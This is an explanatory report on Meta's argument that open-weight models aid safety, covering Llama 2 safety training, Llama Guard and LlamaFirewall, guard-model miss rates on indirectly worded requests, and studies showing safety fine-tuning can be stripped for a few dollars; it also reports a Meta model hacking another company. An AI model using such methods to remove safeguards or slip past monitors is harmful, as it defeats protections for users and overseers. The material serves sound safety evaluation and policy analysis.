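# Meta's case that open models spread safety tools, and the evidence that their safeguards can be removed

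## What open release changes, and why Meta says it makes AI safer

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has let anyone download many of its large language models, most of them under the name Llama. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, have defended this as good for both safety and competition. Critics reply that a developer loses most of its control over how people use a model once they can download it.

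A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Meta and LeCun usually call such models "open source". The term comes from software, where programmers can read the code to see what it does, but they can't do that with a model's billions of weights.

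### How Llama 2 learned to refuse

A newly trained model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers change that by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail how Meta safety-trained the models it released in July 2023.

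Annotators first wrote prompts together with the answers the model ought to give. Some of the prompts tried to draw out something harmful, and for those the annotator wrote a safe reply. Meta stopped at 27,540 written examples, safety and ordinary helpfulness together. It then moved to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an annotator sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. From more than 1.4 million such comparisons, along with public data, Meta trained two reward models, which are separate models that score an answer, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Training a reward model means making this quantity small:

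loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, y_c is the answer the annotator chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version, then generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta used the reward models to select the best ones and fine-tuned on them. Later rounds added a second reinforcement-learning method.

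Meta's safety training had one extra step, called context distillation. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt, collected the more careful answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the sentence. Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

The change in behaviour was large. Asked to write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version wrote one, while the final version refused. During development, more than 350 people tried to make the models give answers that broke the safety guidelines. On the smallest model, the number of prompts that succeeded fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Meta ran these tests itself, mostly in English, and Touvron and colleagues warned that the content standards behind their safety comparison probably favoured Llama 2-Chat.

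Safety data made up a fairly small part of the training mix. In an experiment on proportions, the full safety set had about 100,000 samples, compared with 900,000 for helpfulness. The effect of this training is stored in the same weights that Meta later published, so anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model again with examples that teach the opposite behavior, as researchers began to show in 2023. Meta also published the raw Llama 2, which had no safety training. Touvron and colleagues told developers to add their own protections before using it.

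### Who controls the safeguards

Safety training is a built-in safeguard because it changes the model's weights. External safeguards, such as filters on prompts and answers or systems that flag suspicious accounts, run alongside the model. Where the model runs determines which safeguards the developer still controls after release. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) distinguish between running a model locally and using it through a hosting company.

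| Where the model runs | Built-in safeguards | External safeguards | Repair or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer controls them | The developer controls them | The developer can patch the model or switch it off |
| A hosting company that offers an open-weight model | The host can keep or alter them | The host controls them, perhaps in agreement with the developer | The host can update or drop its copy; other copies remain |
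| The user's own machine | The user can keep or alter them | The user decides whether to run any | The developer can publish a new version; nobody has to install it |

Clever prompts can get past the safety training of both open and closed models, and some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, which can also weaken refusals. But a company that notices abuse on its own service can close the account, which it can't do when someone runs downloaded weights. Meta's Llama 2 licence came with a policy that forbids harmful uses, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

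### Finding faults and sharing tools

Meta's case has several premises, and some could be true even if others are false. LeCun no longer speaks for the company. He announced on 19 November 2025 that he would leave at the end of that year to found a startup (Channels TV, 2025), so he was giving his own views when he spoke at the United Nations Open Source Week in June 2026. In that speech, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun recalled trying to persuade Meta's leadership to support an international open model, a plan that "didn't quite fly".

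Neither man has held that every model should be open. LeCun ruled that out in his 2023 Senate testimony, discussed next. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

The oldest premise in Meta's case is that outsiders find and fix faults. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that open release lets more people test a system for vulnerabilities, "which can then be mitigated in a transparent way by an open community". Zuckerberg repeated the point on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on how to distribute superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity). He wrote that widely deployed open-source systems have proven more secure because more people can spot weaknesses, harden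 the systems and upgrade. He gave the recent example of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had used open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

In the example, a defender uses an open model to repair software, which doesn't support the premise that outsiders find and fix faults in the model itself. Good evidence would be a record of faults that outsiders found in released weights, with a count of how many running copies later received the fix. The claim that outsiders can find faults has decent support. Kapoor and colleagues list interpretability, security and safety research that needs access to weights, though tracing a bias to its origin often takes the training data as well. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that closed developers frequently adopt risk-mitigation practices first developed on open models.

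The case for open release is much weaker on fixing flaws than on finding them. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the host of a closed model can roll out a repair to everyone, while a repair to an open model works only where downstream developers install it. A flaw in a popular base model can also be present in many applications at once. Some users of ordinary open-source software never update either, but an attacker who finds a model more useful with the flaw has a reason to keep the old copy.

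A related premise is that open release helps developers who could not build good safeguards alone. In the same testimony, LeCun spoke of giving businesses and researchers "tools that would be challenging to build themselves". He meant AI models and the computing power behind them, but the point extends to safety. Touvron and colleagues noted that fine-tuning a model to the standard of a commercial product can require a lot of computing and human annotation, and that companies often don't disclose their methods. They published theirs in the hope that others would reproduce and improve it. Meta also provided sample code with Llama 2 for filtering inputs and outputs, and later released Purple Llama, a collection of safety tools that includes the guard model Llama Guard.

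Supporting this premise would require evidence of which developers run these tools in finished products, and whether they would otherwise have run none. Download counts show neither. Kapoor and colleagues observed in 2024 that nobody had settled how an open model's developer and its users divide responsibility for safety, which makes it easy for each to assume the other has dealt with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that effective safeguards do not ensure safety by themselves, because adoption varies between developers.

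A more basic problem is that a company can publish a filter, a test set and a training recipe while keeping its most capable model on its own servers. If the benefit comes from the shared tools, it justifies releasing the model only where developers need those particular weights to make the tools work, or where they would otherwise build on a less careful company's model. The second is a real possibility, and Meta's case would be stronger with evidence about it.

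### Defenders, attackers and concentrated power

Much of the safety case in Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, rests on defenders having greater numbers and resources. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can "check bad actors with less compute" (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). With the same model, whoever has more compute, or computing power, can get more work done. The 2026 essay extends this argument with a thought experiment. One person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to harden every system.

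This is an empirical claim, and it could be true in some fields but not others. In cybersecurity, it depends on whether defenders find and fix vulnerabilities faster than attackers exploit them after a capable model is released. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, provided that defenders keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them, and that better models do not shift the advantage to attackers. An attacker needs only one vulnerability that defenders have missed. Even if defenders together have more compute than a criminal gang, a small hospital may have nobody to install the patch.

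The premise fits biology less well, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software update. Zuckerberg partly concedes this in his essay, where he calls for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risk and proposes controls on the physical production of dangerous materials. He also proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can secure critical systems early. That would give defenders a head start, which equal access alone does not provide.

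LeCun has put more weight on a different danger, that a few companies will control AI. In autumn 2023 he wrote that this kept him up at night, not the "preposterous" doomsday scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future controlled by a few companies*. In his UN speech he argued that AI assistants will soon stand between people and nearly all their information, that every assistant has biases, and that most countries cannot afford to train their own. He concluded that a society needs many assistants for the same reason it needs many newspapers, and that an open model each country can adapt is the affordable way to get them. Zuckerberg focuses more on power than culture. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is that leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

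In the otherwise hostile essay *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*, Wright (2024) rightly calls the concentration argument "pretty strong". Fully supporting it would require evidence that open release spreads power, and that evidence is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues expected open models to increase competition among companies that build applications, but thought them unlikely to loosen the concentrated markets for chips and computing. They estimated that training the Llama 2 family would cost about 6 million dollars at early-2024 prices, so even the supply of open models depends on a few rich organisations being willing to keep releasing them. Zuckerberg promises in his own essay that Meta will "resume" releasing some open models, which implies a pause.

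Even if open release does spread power, that doesn't change the size of the other danger. Wright objected that LeCun answers only people who fear an AI takeover, when many critics worry about someone using a model to make a bioweapon or crash a financial system. Platformer complained that Zuckerberg's 2026 essay recasts safety as a question of who holds power and passes over whether anyone can control the systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay came out.

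LeCun tends to respond to such worries by questioning the motives of the people who raise them. In November 2026 he accused Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of exaggerating dangers to get governments to outlaw open models. He was replying to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony that nobody can monitor released weights or take them back (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Amodei may well have a commercial interest in saying so, but his claim about the weights is correct.

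### How much a release adds

If the last premise is right, and attackers can learn nothing from today's models that they couldn't find with a search engine, removing the models' safeguards gains them little. LeCun made this argument at the UN, calling the dangers "very widely overstated". Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, reports LeCun's reasoning about bioweapons, which is that a recipe is fairly easy to get but building the weapon is extremely hard.

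Researchers call the quantity at issue marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models, search engines and other tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues, whose 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat and the likely attacker.
2. Establish how much of that harm happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
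4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that research could not yet measure the added risk in most areas. This doesn't establish whether the risk is large or small, though supporters of open release sometimes cite it as evidence that open models add little risk. Where the researchers could assess the added risk, it varied by harm. It was low for vulnerability detection but considerable for open image generators, which people had already fine-tuned to make sexual images of real individuals without their consent.

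The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only their usual tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described one in May 2024 in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* The research institute RAND ran a simulated bioweapons exercise, in which participants with language models did no better than a control group with internet access. This result was a fair reason not to be alarmed about the models of the time.

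A null result from 2024 is a poor guide to the risks of later models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so both kinds have long since surpassed the systems behind that result. LeCun acknowledged in his UN speech that language models can invent new things in mathematics and coding, and coding is the skill a cyberattack needs. If developers compare each release only with the models already available, the baseline shifts each time, and a long series of small increases in risk can pass without alarm even though the last model is far more dangerous than the first. Because nobody can recall released weights, a developer who underestimates a model's risk cannot undo its release.

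Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether developers who want a safe product but can't build their own protections adopt the tools that Meta and others share. Surveys, deployment records and comparisons between companies could answer it. The second is whether someone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, which has to be tested by trying. The answers can easily differ, because even if every bank installs a filter, a fraudster can run the same model without it.

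## How Meta's safety tools work and who uses them

Most of the safety tools that Meta shares belong to Purple Llama, a project it launched on 7 December 2023. Meta said in *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) that it aimed to "level the playing field" for developers who build on generative AI. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it, and Meta wanted the project to do both.

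### From Purple Llama to LlamaFirewall

The first release had two tools. Llama Guard is a guard model, which is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. CyberSec Eval is a set of tests that measure how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks. Alongside them, Meta promoted its Responsible Use Guide, which told developers to filter all of a model's inputs and outputs. Willison, in a post also titled *Announcing Purple Llama*, was disappointed that the 27-page guide mentioned prompt injection only once and described it incorrectly. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, to make the model do something its user didn't ask for.

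Meta later filled that gap. By early 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the collection included Prompt Guard, which detects prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts written to override safety training), and Code Shield, which filters insecure code as a model produces it. The second version of CyberSec Eval added tests of how easily prompt injections fool a model, and the third added tests of how well a model can write targeted scam messages or carry out an attack by itself.

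Meta announced its last big batch of safety tools on 29 April 2025 in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025): Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2, CyberSec Eval 4 and a new tool called LlamaFirewall. LlamaFirewall is for agents, which are models that act through other software. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts. Prompt Guard 2 scans incoming text for attacks, an experimental checker reads the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has shifted, and Code Shield inspects the code the agent writes.

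Meta's open-weight releases in 2026 have come with more safety advice than safety tools. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, strongly recommends deploying it with additional guardrails, but the released files don't include a guard model. Meta ran some of its safety tests on Muse Glimmer combined with filters on prompts and answers, so a developer who deploys the weights alone may get less protection than Meta tested. In October Meta announced a much larger model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), which describes open release as "part of how safety work advances across the field". The announcement names seven companies that serve the model, but no filter to run with it. Meta's developer site still carries documentation for an older tool, *Llama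 Prompt Guard 2*, beside the pages for its Muse models.

### How Llama Guard labels a conversation

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, made the first version by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, to do one job. A check runs like this:

1. The application assembles a text with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer, a numbered list of hazard categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format for the verdict.
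2. Llama Guard generates the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates.
3. A developer who wants a score instead of a yes or no can take the probability that Llama Guard gave to its first word and set a threshold.
4. The developer's own code acts on the result. It might block the message, send a stock reply, alert a person or do nothing.

Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls into an unsafe category, criminal planning.

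A developer can check prompts, answers or both. Checking prompts stops a harmful request before it reaches the main model. Checking only answers gives the main model a chance to respond safely first. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card, reports that in some internal tests, filtering prompts reduced violations more than filtering answers did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

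The first version of Llama Guard had six categories of unsafe content: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Llama Guard 4 has 14, including privacy, defamation, elections, and weapons of mass destruction. Thirteen follow a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta added the fourteenth, which covers abuse of tools that run code.

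Developers can also supply their own list of categories. Inan and colleagues trained the model for this by sometimes removing the violated category from an example and changing the label to "safe", which taught the model to judge only by the categories it was given. This is useful to companies whose needs differ from Meta's, such as a medical service that has to discuss drugs or a children's app that might ban far more than Meta does.

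The training set was small. Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, generated answers with an internal Llama model and had Meta's in-house red team label both. They used about 10,500 of the resulting 13,997 labelled prompt-and-response pairs for training and the rest for testing. The categories were uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about self-harm. Training ran for 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which a fairly small company could afford.

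Inan and colleagues scored the filter by recall, the share of unsafe items it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two across all thresholds, and a perfect filter scores 1. Because 48% of the prompts in Meta's set were unsafe, random guessing would score about 0.48 there.

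In Meta's own test, Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts and 0.953 on responses, against 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. That comparison favours Llama Guard, which had trained on the same categories and the same kind of data. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847, just behind OpenAI's 0.856. Neither had trained on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, where Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588. These were good results for 2023. Inan and colleagues warned that all the fine-tuning data was in English and that an attacker might be able to manipulate Llama Guard with a prompt injection.

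### Missed harms and false alarms

Later tests showed weaker results. In Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, a little better than Llama Guard 3 on both counts. Across seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. On prompts with a single image, it caught 41%.

Because most traffic is harmless, a filter with an 11% false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless answers than harmful ones. If a service produces a million answers a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a filter with Meta's rates would catch 690 of those and also flag about 110,000 harmless answers, so roughly one flag in 160 would be right. The real false-alarm rate may be much lower, since ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than Meta's test items. Still, a developer who sees thousands of paying customers wrongly blocked has a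 strong reason to raise the threshold or switch the filter off.

Independent tests also show that the share of examples Llama Guard flags varies widely by version. In one set of legal-domain tests in *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark that groups safety rules by field, the original Llama Guard flagged an average of 11% of examples across risk categories, Llama Guard 2 flagged 87%, and the smallest Llama Guard 3 flagged 44%. Each category had at most a few dozen examples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but developers can't assume that a newer version is stricter.

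Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether filters catch the harmful requests that a model would answer, since a filter adds nothing by catching requests the model would refuse anyway. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared versions of each that kept the intent but varied in how openly they stated it. Karne sent these to Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, and to four guard models, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless real prompts.

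Gemma answered 12 of the requests in their bluntest wording and 340 in their least explicit wording. The table shows that the guards were also weaker against less explicit wording. Its last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the bluntest wording but answered in a milder one.

| Guard model | Missed when stated plainly | Missed when stated indirectly | Reached Gemma unflagged and got an answer, of 344 |
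|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 23% | 85% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 11% | 60% | 245 |
| WildGuard (academic) | 12% | 46% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 26% | 41% | 153 |

Judges rated most of Gemma's answers to these 344 requests harmful, so the model wasn't just answering a more innocent question. Combining guards barely helped. Even with a threshold loose enough to allow a 10% false-alarm rate, the guards on average still let through more than a third of the 344 requests.

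The result counts less against Meta because Karne tested Llama Guard 3, not its successor, and ran the guards only on the prompts. A filter on Gemma's answers might have caught some of what got past, because an answer often makes explicit what the prompt only implied. But if developers run Llama Guard only on prompts, as an inexpensive first check, it will probably fail in many of the cases where they need it.

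The study also supports one part of Meta's argument, that openness lets outsiders find and repair faults in safety tools. Karne could look inside Qwen3Guard because its weights are public, and found that its internal measure of harm fell as the wording became less explicit. Among requests that Gemma would answer, fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on examples at every level of explicitness raised the share it caught from 24% to 89%. Karne published the data and code, but each developer who runs Qwen3Guard still has to install a corrected version.

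### Who runs the filters

Meta's launch announcement named 20 partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, and cited more than 100 million downloads of Llama models. Neither figure shows use of the safety tools, because a partner may not use them itself and people can download a model without using the filter that goes with it.

Meta's Purple Llama code has about 4,200 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, up from about 2,900 in early 2025. A star is a bookmark, so the increase shows little beyond growing interest. For comparison, the code for running the original Llama models has 59,500 stars.

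Llama Guard is easy to get. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes version 4 as ready for commercial use, and Microsoft's catalogue includes Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, an earlier version that handles images as well as text. According to its documentation page *Llama Guard*, Mozilla.ai supports Llama Guard 3 in its guardrail library but has deliberately left out Llama Guard 4, whose image-handling design differs from that of the text-only versions.

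Some hosting companies publish figures that come closer to measuring use. Replicate's *meta/llama-guard-4-12b* shows 76,900 runs. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, shows on its page *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) that the two busiest applications have sent the filter 226 million and 140 million tokens (word fragments). If one check takes about 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the busiest application has made about 226,000 checks. At the listed price of 18 cents per million tokens, those checks would cost about 41 dollars.

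Real applications do run Llama Guard, and cost hardly explains why others don't. These figures leave out people who run the filter on their own machines, and they could easily be the larger group. The figures also don't show whether the tools have spread, which would require knowing how many services are built on open-weight models and what share of them filter prompts or answers. A survey of deployers could supply that, or an audit that sends test requests to a random sample of services.

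The named users are mostly large companies. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that Meta runs LlamaFirewall in its own products. In April 2025 Meta was working with AT&T, Bell Canada and Zendesk to build its detectors for AI-generated audio into their systems. Companies like these have security departments and would probably have bought or built safety tools anyway. Meta's argument concerns developers who would otherwise go without them, and who are much harder to observe.

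Developers could already use moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google when Llama Guard came out in 2023. But Inan and colleagues pointed out that each service enforced a fixed policy and that nobody could fine-tune them. Llama Guard gave a new option to companies that needed their own rules or couldn't send customers' messages to an outside service.

Other developers have since released guard models, including Alibaba, OpenAI, Google (ShieldGemma) and IBM (Granite Guardian). Meta may have encouraged this by showing that a small fine-tuned language model could do the job, but the similarity of the products doesn't establish that it did. Shared hazard categories are also weak evidence, since Meta took most of its current list from MLCommons. Karne's experiment provides one small sign of direct influence, because it used Llama Guard's policy with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which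 judges text against whatever written policy its user supplies. However, that policy was Karne's choice rather than OpenAI's.

Meta also used data shared by two companies that kept the weights of their best models closed. It trained Llama Guard, a safety tool, on prompts from Anthropic, and one of the tool's main tests came from OpenAI.

The tools themselves also work with closed models. Sahana Chennabasappa, lead author of the LlamaFirewall paper, told Help Net Security that LlamaFirewall works with "any AI system, open or closed". Llama Guard needs only the text of a conversation, so it can filter conversations with a closed model. Building a guard model does require a language model to start from, but a small one is enough. Meta built the first Llama Guard on a model with 7 billion parameters, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. The filters therefore don't depend on Meta releasing its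 most capable weights.

Safety filters could block more harmful requests if more services ran them. As a hypothetical example, if services handling 60% of all harmful requests ran a filter that caught 80% of the ones it saw, the filter would block 48% of the total (0.6 × 0.8). If every service ran it, that would rise to 80%.

The value of r should be measured on requests that the main model would otherwise answer. In Karne's test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 4% of those requests when they were worded least explicitly. With s still at 0.6, the share blocked would be 2.4%. If someone downloads the model and runs it privately without a filter, the share blocked is zero, however many companies install one, and the only safeguards left are those built into the weights.

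## How cheaply safety training can be removed, and what resists removal

About three months after Llama 2's release, researchers began to show how easily its safety training could be removed. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, including two of Meta's. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used the largest version, with 70 billion parameters. Each team compared refusal rates before and after fine-tuning and checked whether the model could still do ordinary tasks.

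| Experiment | Model | Reported cost | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | General ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | 100 examples, one hour on a graphics processor | 100% | 0.5% | Average over six tests fell from 55.8 to 55.1 |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Under $200 | 99% | 2% | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200 | 95% | 0.6% | Up one point on each of two tests |

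Fine-tuning also made the other models that Yang and colleagues tested answer harmful questions. The eight models answered between 0 and 25.5% of the harmful test questions before fine-tuning and between 98 and 99.5% afterwards. Gade and colleagues estimated that the computing Meta used to train the 13-billion-parameter model cost about $553,000, so undoing the safety training cost less than 1/2,700 of that.

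A model that rarely refuses may still give useless answers. For one of their tests, Gade and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss a model that agrees and then writes nonsense. They therefore also paid people to read answers to 783 harmful requests, and one rater judged the answers between moderately and very helpful. The raters judged only the text, so their ratings don't show whether a criminal could have carried out the instructions.

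Lermen and colleagues also found that a simple prompting trick, with no change to the weights, lowered the refusal rate of the original Llama 2-Chat models to between 35 and 55%. Fine-tuning prevented refusals far more reliably and didn't require the trick. By then, other people had already published "uncensored" versions of Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter version that ranked highest on Hugging Face's leaderboard refused 13% of the requests in the stock-phrase test. Neither Gade's team nor Lermen's released its altered model.

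### Falling costs and newer models

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for less than 50 cents and from the 70-billion-parameter version for less than 2.50 dollars, with little loss on standard tests. The larger model took 45 minutes. The drop from Lermen's 200 dollars is partly an artefact, because that figure was an upper limit that included producing the training examples, while Volkov reused examples from the earlier projects. Volkov warns that the success score counts any attempt to answer, however poor.

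Volkov's method produces an add-on of less than 100 megabytes that works on anyone's copy of Llama 3. Its small size may matter more than the price, because one person can pay the 2.50 dollars and share the add-on with everyone else for free. According to Volkov, a good version of the 70-billion-parameter model with its safeguards removed was publicly available 20 days after Meta released the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but they need much less skill to download a model that someone else has already altered.

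The best evidence for newer models comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and of Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. Answers received a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because some altered models looked very harmful but had lost much of their competence. Under that condition, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on every model.

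*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral families and found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones.

### Why a small change is enough

A language model learns chemistry, programming and the style of a scam email from the text it is trained on early in training. Safety training comes later and mostly changes whether the model answers, leaving its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, which a little more fine-tuning can remove.

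The 2023 results fit this account well. Yang and colleagues tested their models on three topics that the 100 examples did not cover, and the models answered anyway. The examples were all in English, but the altered Llama 2 also answered 98.5% of the harmful questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. A hundred examples could hardly have taught a model about malware and fraud in three languages, so they must have switched off a general tendency to refuse. Volkov's add-on is also small, at less than 1% of the roughly 16 gigabytes that the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 take up in the usual format.

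Safety training this shallow can also be lost by accident. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reports that training on ten harmful examples was enough to make both Llama 2-Chat and OpenAI's closed ChatGPT-3.5 answer most harmful prompts. Training on several popular, harmless datasets also weakened the models' refusals. A company that adapts Llama to its own customer service could therefore lose part of the safety training without noticing. Such a company has good reason to run a guard model, which keeps working after the main model changes.

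### Making safeguards last

If safety training fails because the model still has dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to keep it from learning that knowledge at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing documents on topics relevant to biological weapons from the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. In a less strict version, a small model reviewed some of those documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

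The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed topics, and scored no better than chance on the harder question format. They showed no measurable loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text about those topics, over 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those added defences but had no effect on the filtered models.

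This is the strongest result so far for built-in safeguards, but it covers a narrow case. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the document could also read it, which limits what the model adds. A second defence helped the models resist this kind of attack, but no combination of defences held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The models were also small and had no chat training, and the multiple-choice questions tested harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

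The ten-thousand-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that running it for longer would cost little more. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training text. The research dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. If they are right, filtering makes removal far more expensive than Volkov's $2.50. Nobody has yet measured how much text an attacker would need.

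Filtering also suits some harms much better than others. It works on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It does little about hateful language or a general willingness to help with crime, and any model that can write a business email can write a fraudulent one. In hacking, the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists whether filtering could separate the two as an open question. Filtering can fall short even in biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, roughly halving the share of several biology datasets. The model's biology scores were still about what the researchers would have expected without the filtering.

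The other approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer exposes the model to simulated attacks so that later fine-tuning has less effect. Inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps or more. *Open Technical Problems* reports that the best withstand several hundred when outsiders test them. The gap probably arises because inventors choose which attacks to test, while real attackers can keep trying different ones.

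Hossain and colleagues included five defended versions of Llama 3 in their 21 models, and all five failed in the worst case. One used a type of defence that, according to figures Young cites, had cut the success rate of the attack it was trained against from 53% to 10%. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) explains part of the problem. Current defences against fine-tuning improve a model's ordinary safety but leave the harmful knowledge in place, so an attacker can extract it in other ways. The paper also proposes a training method that reduced the success of both kinds of attack. This is encouraging, but earlier defences also did well in their inventors' own tests.

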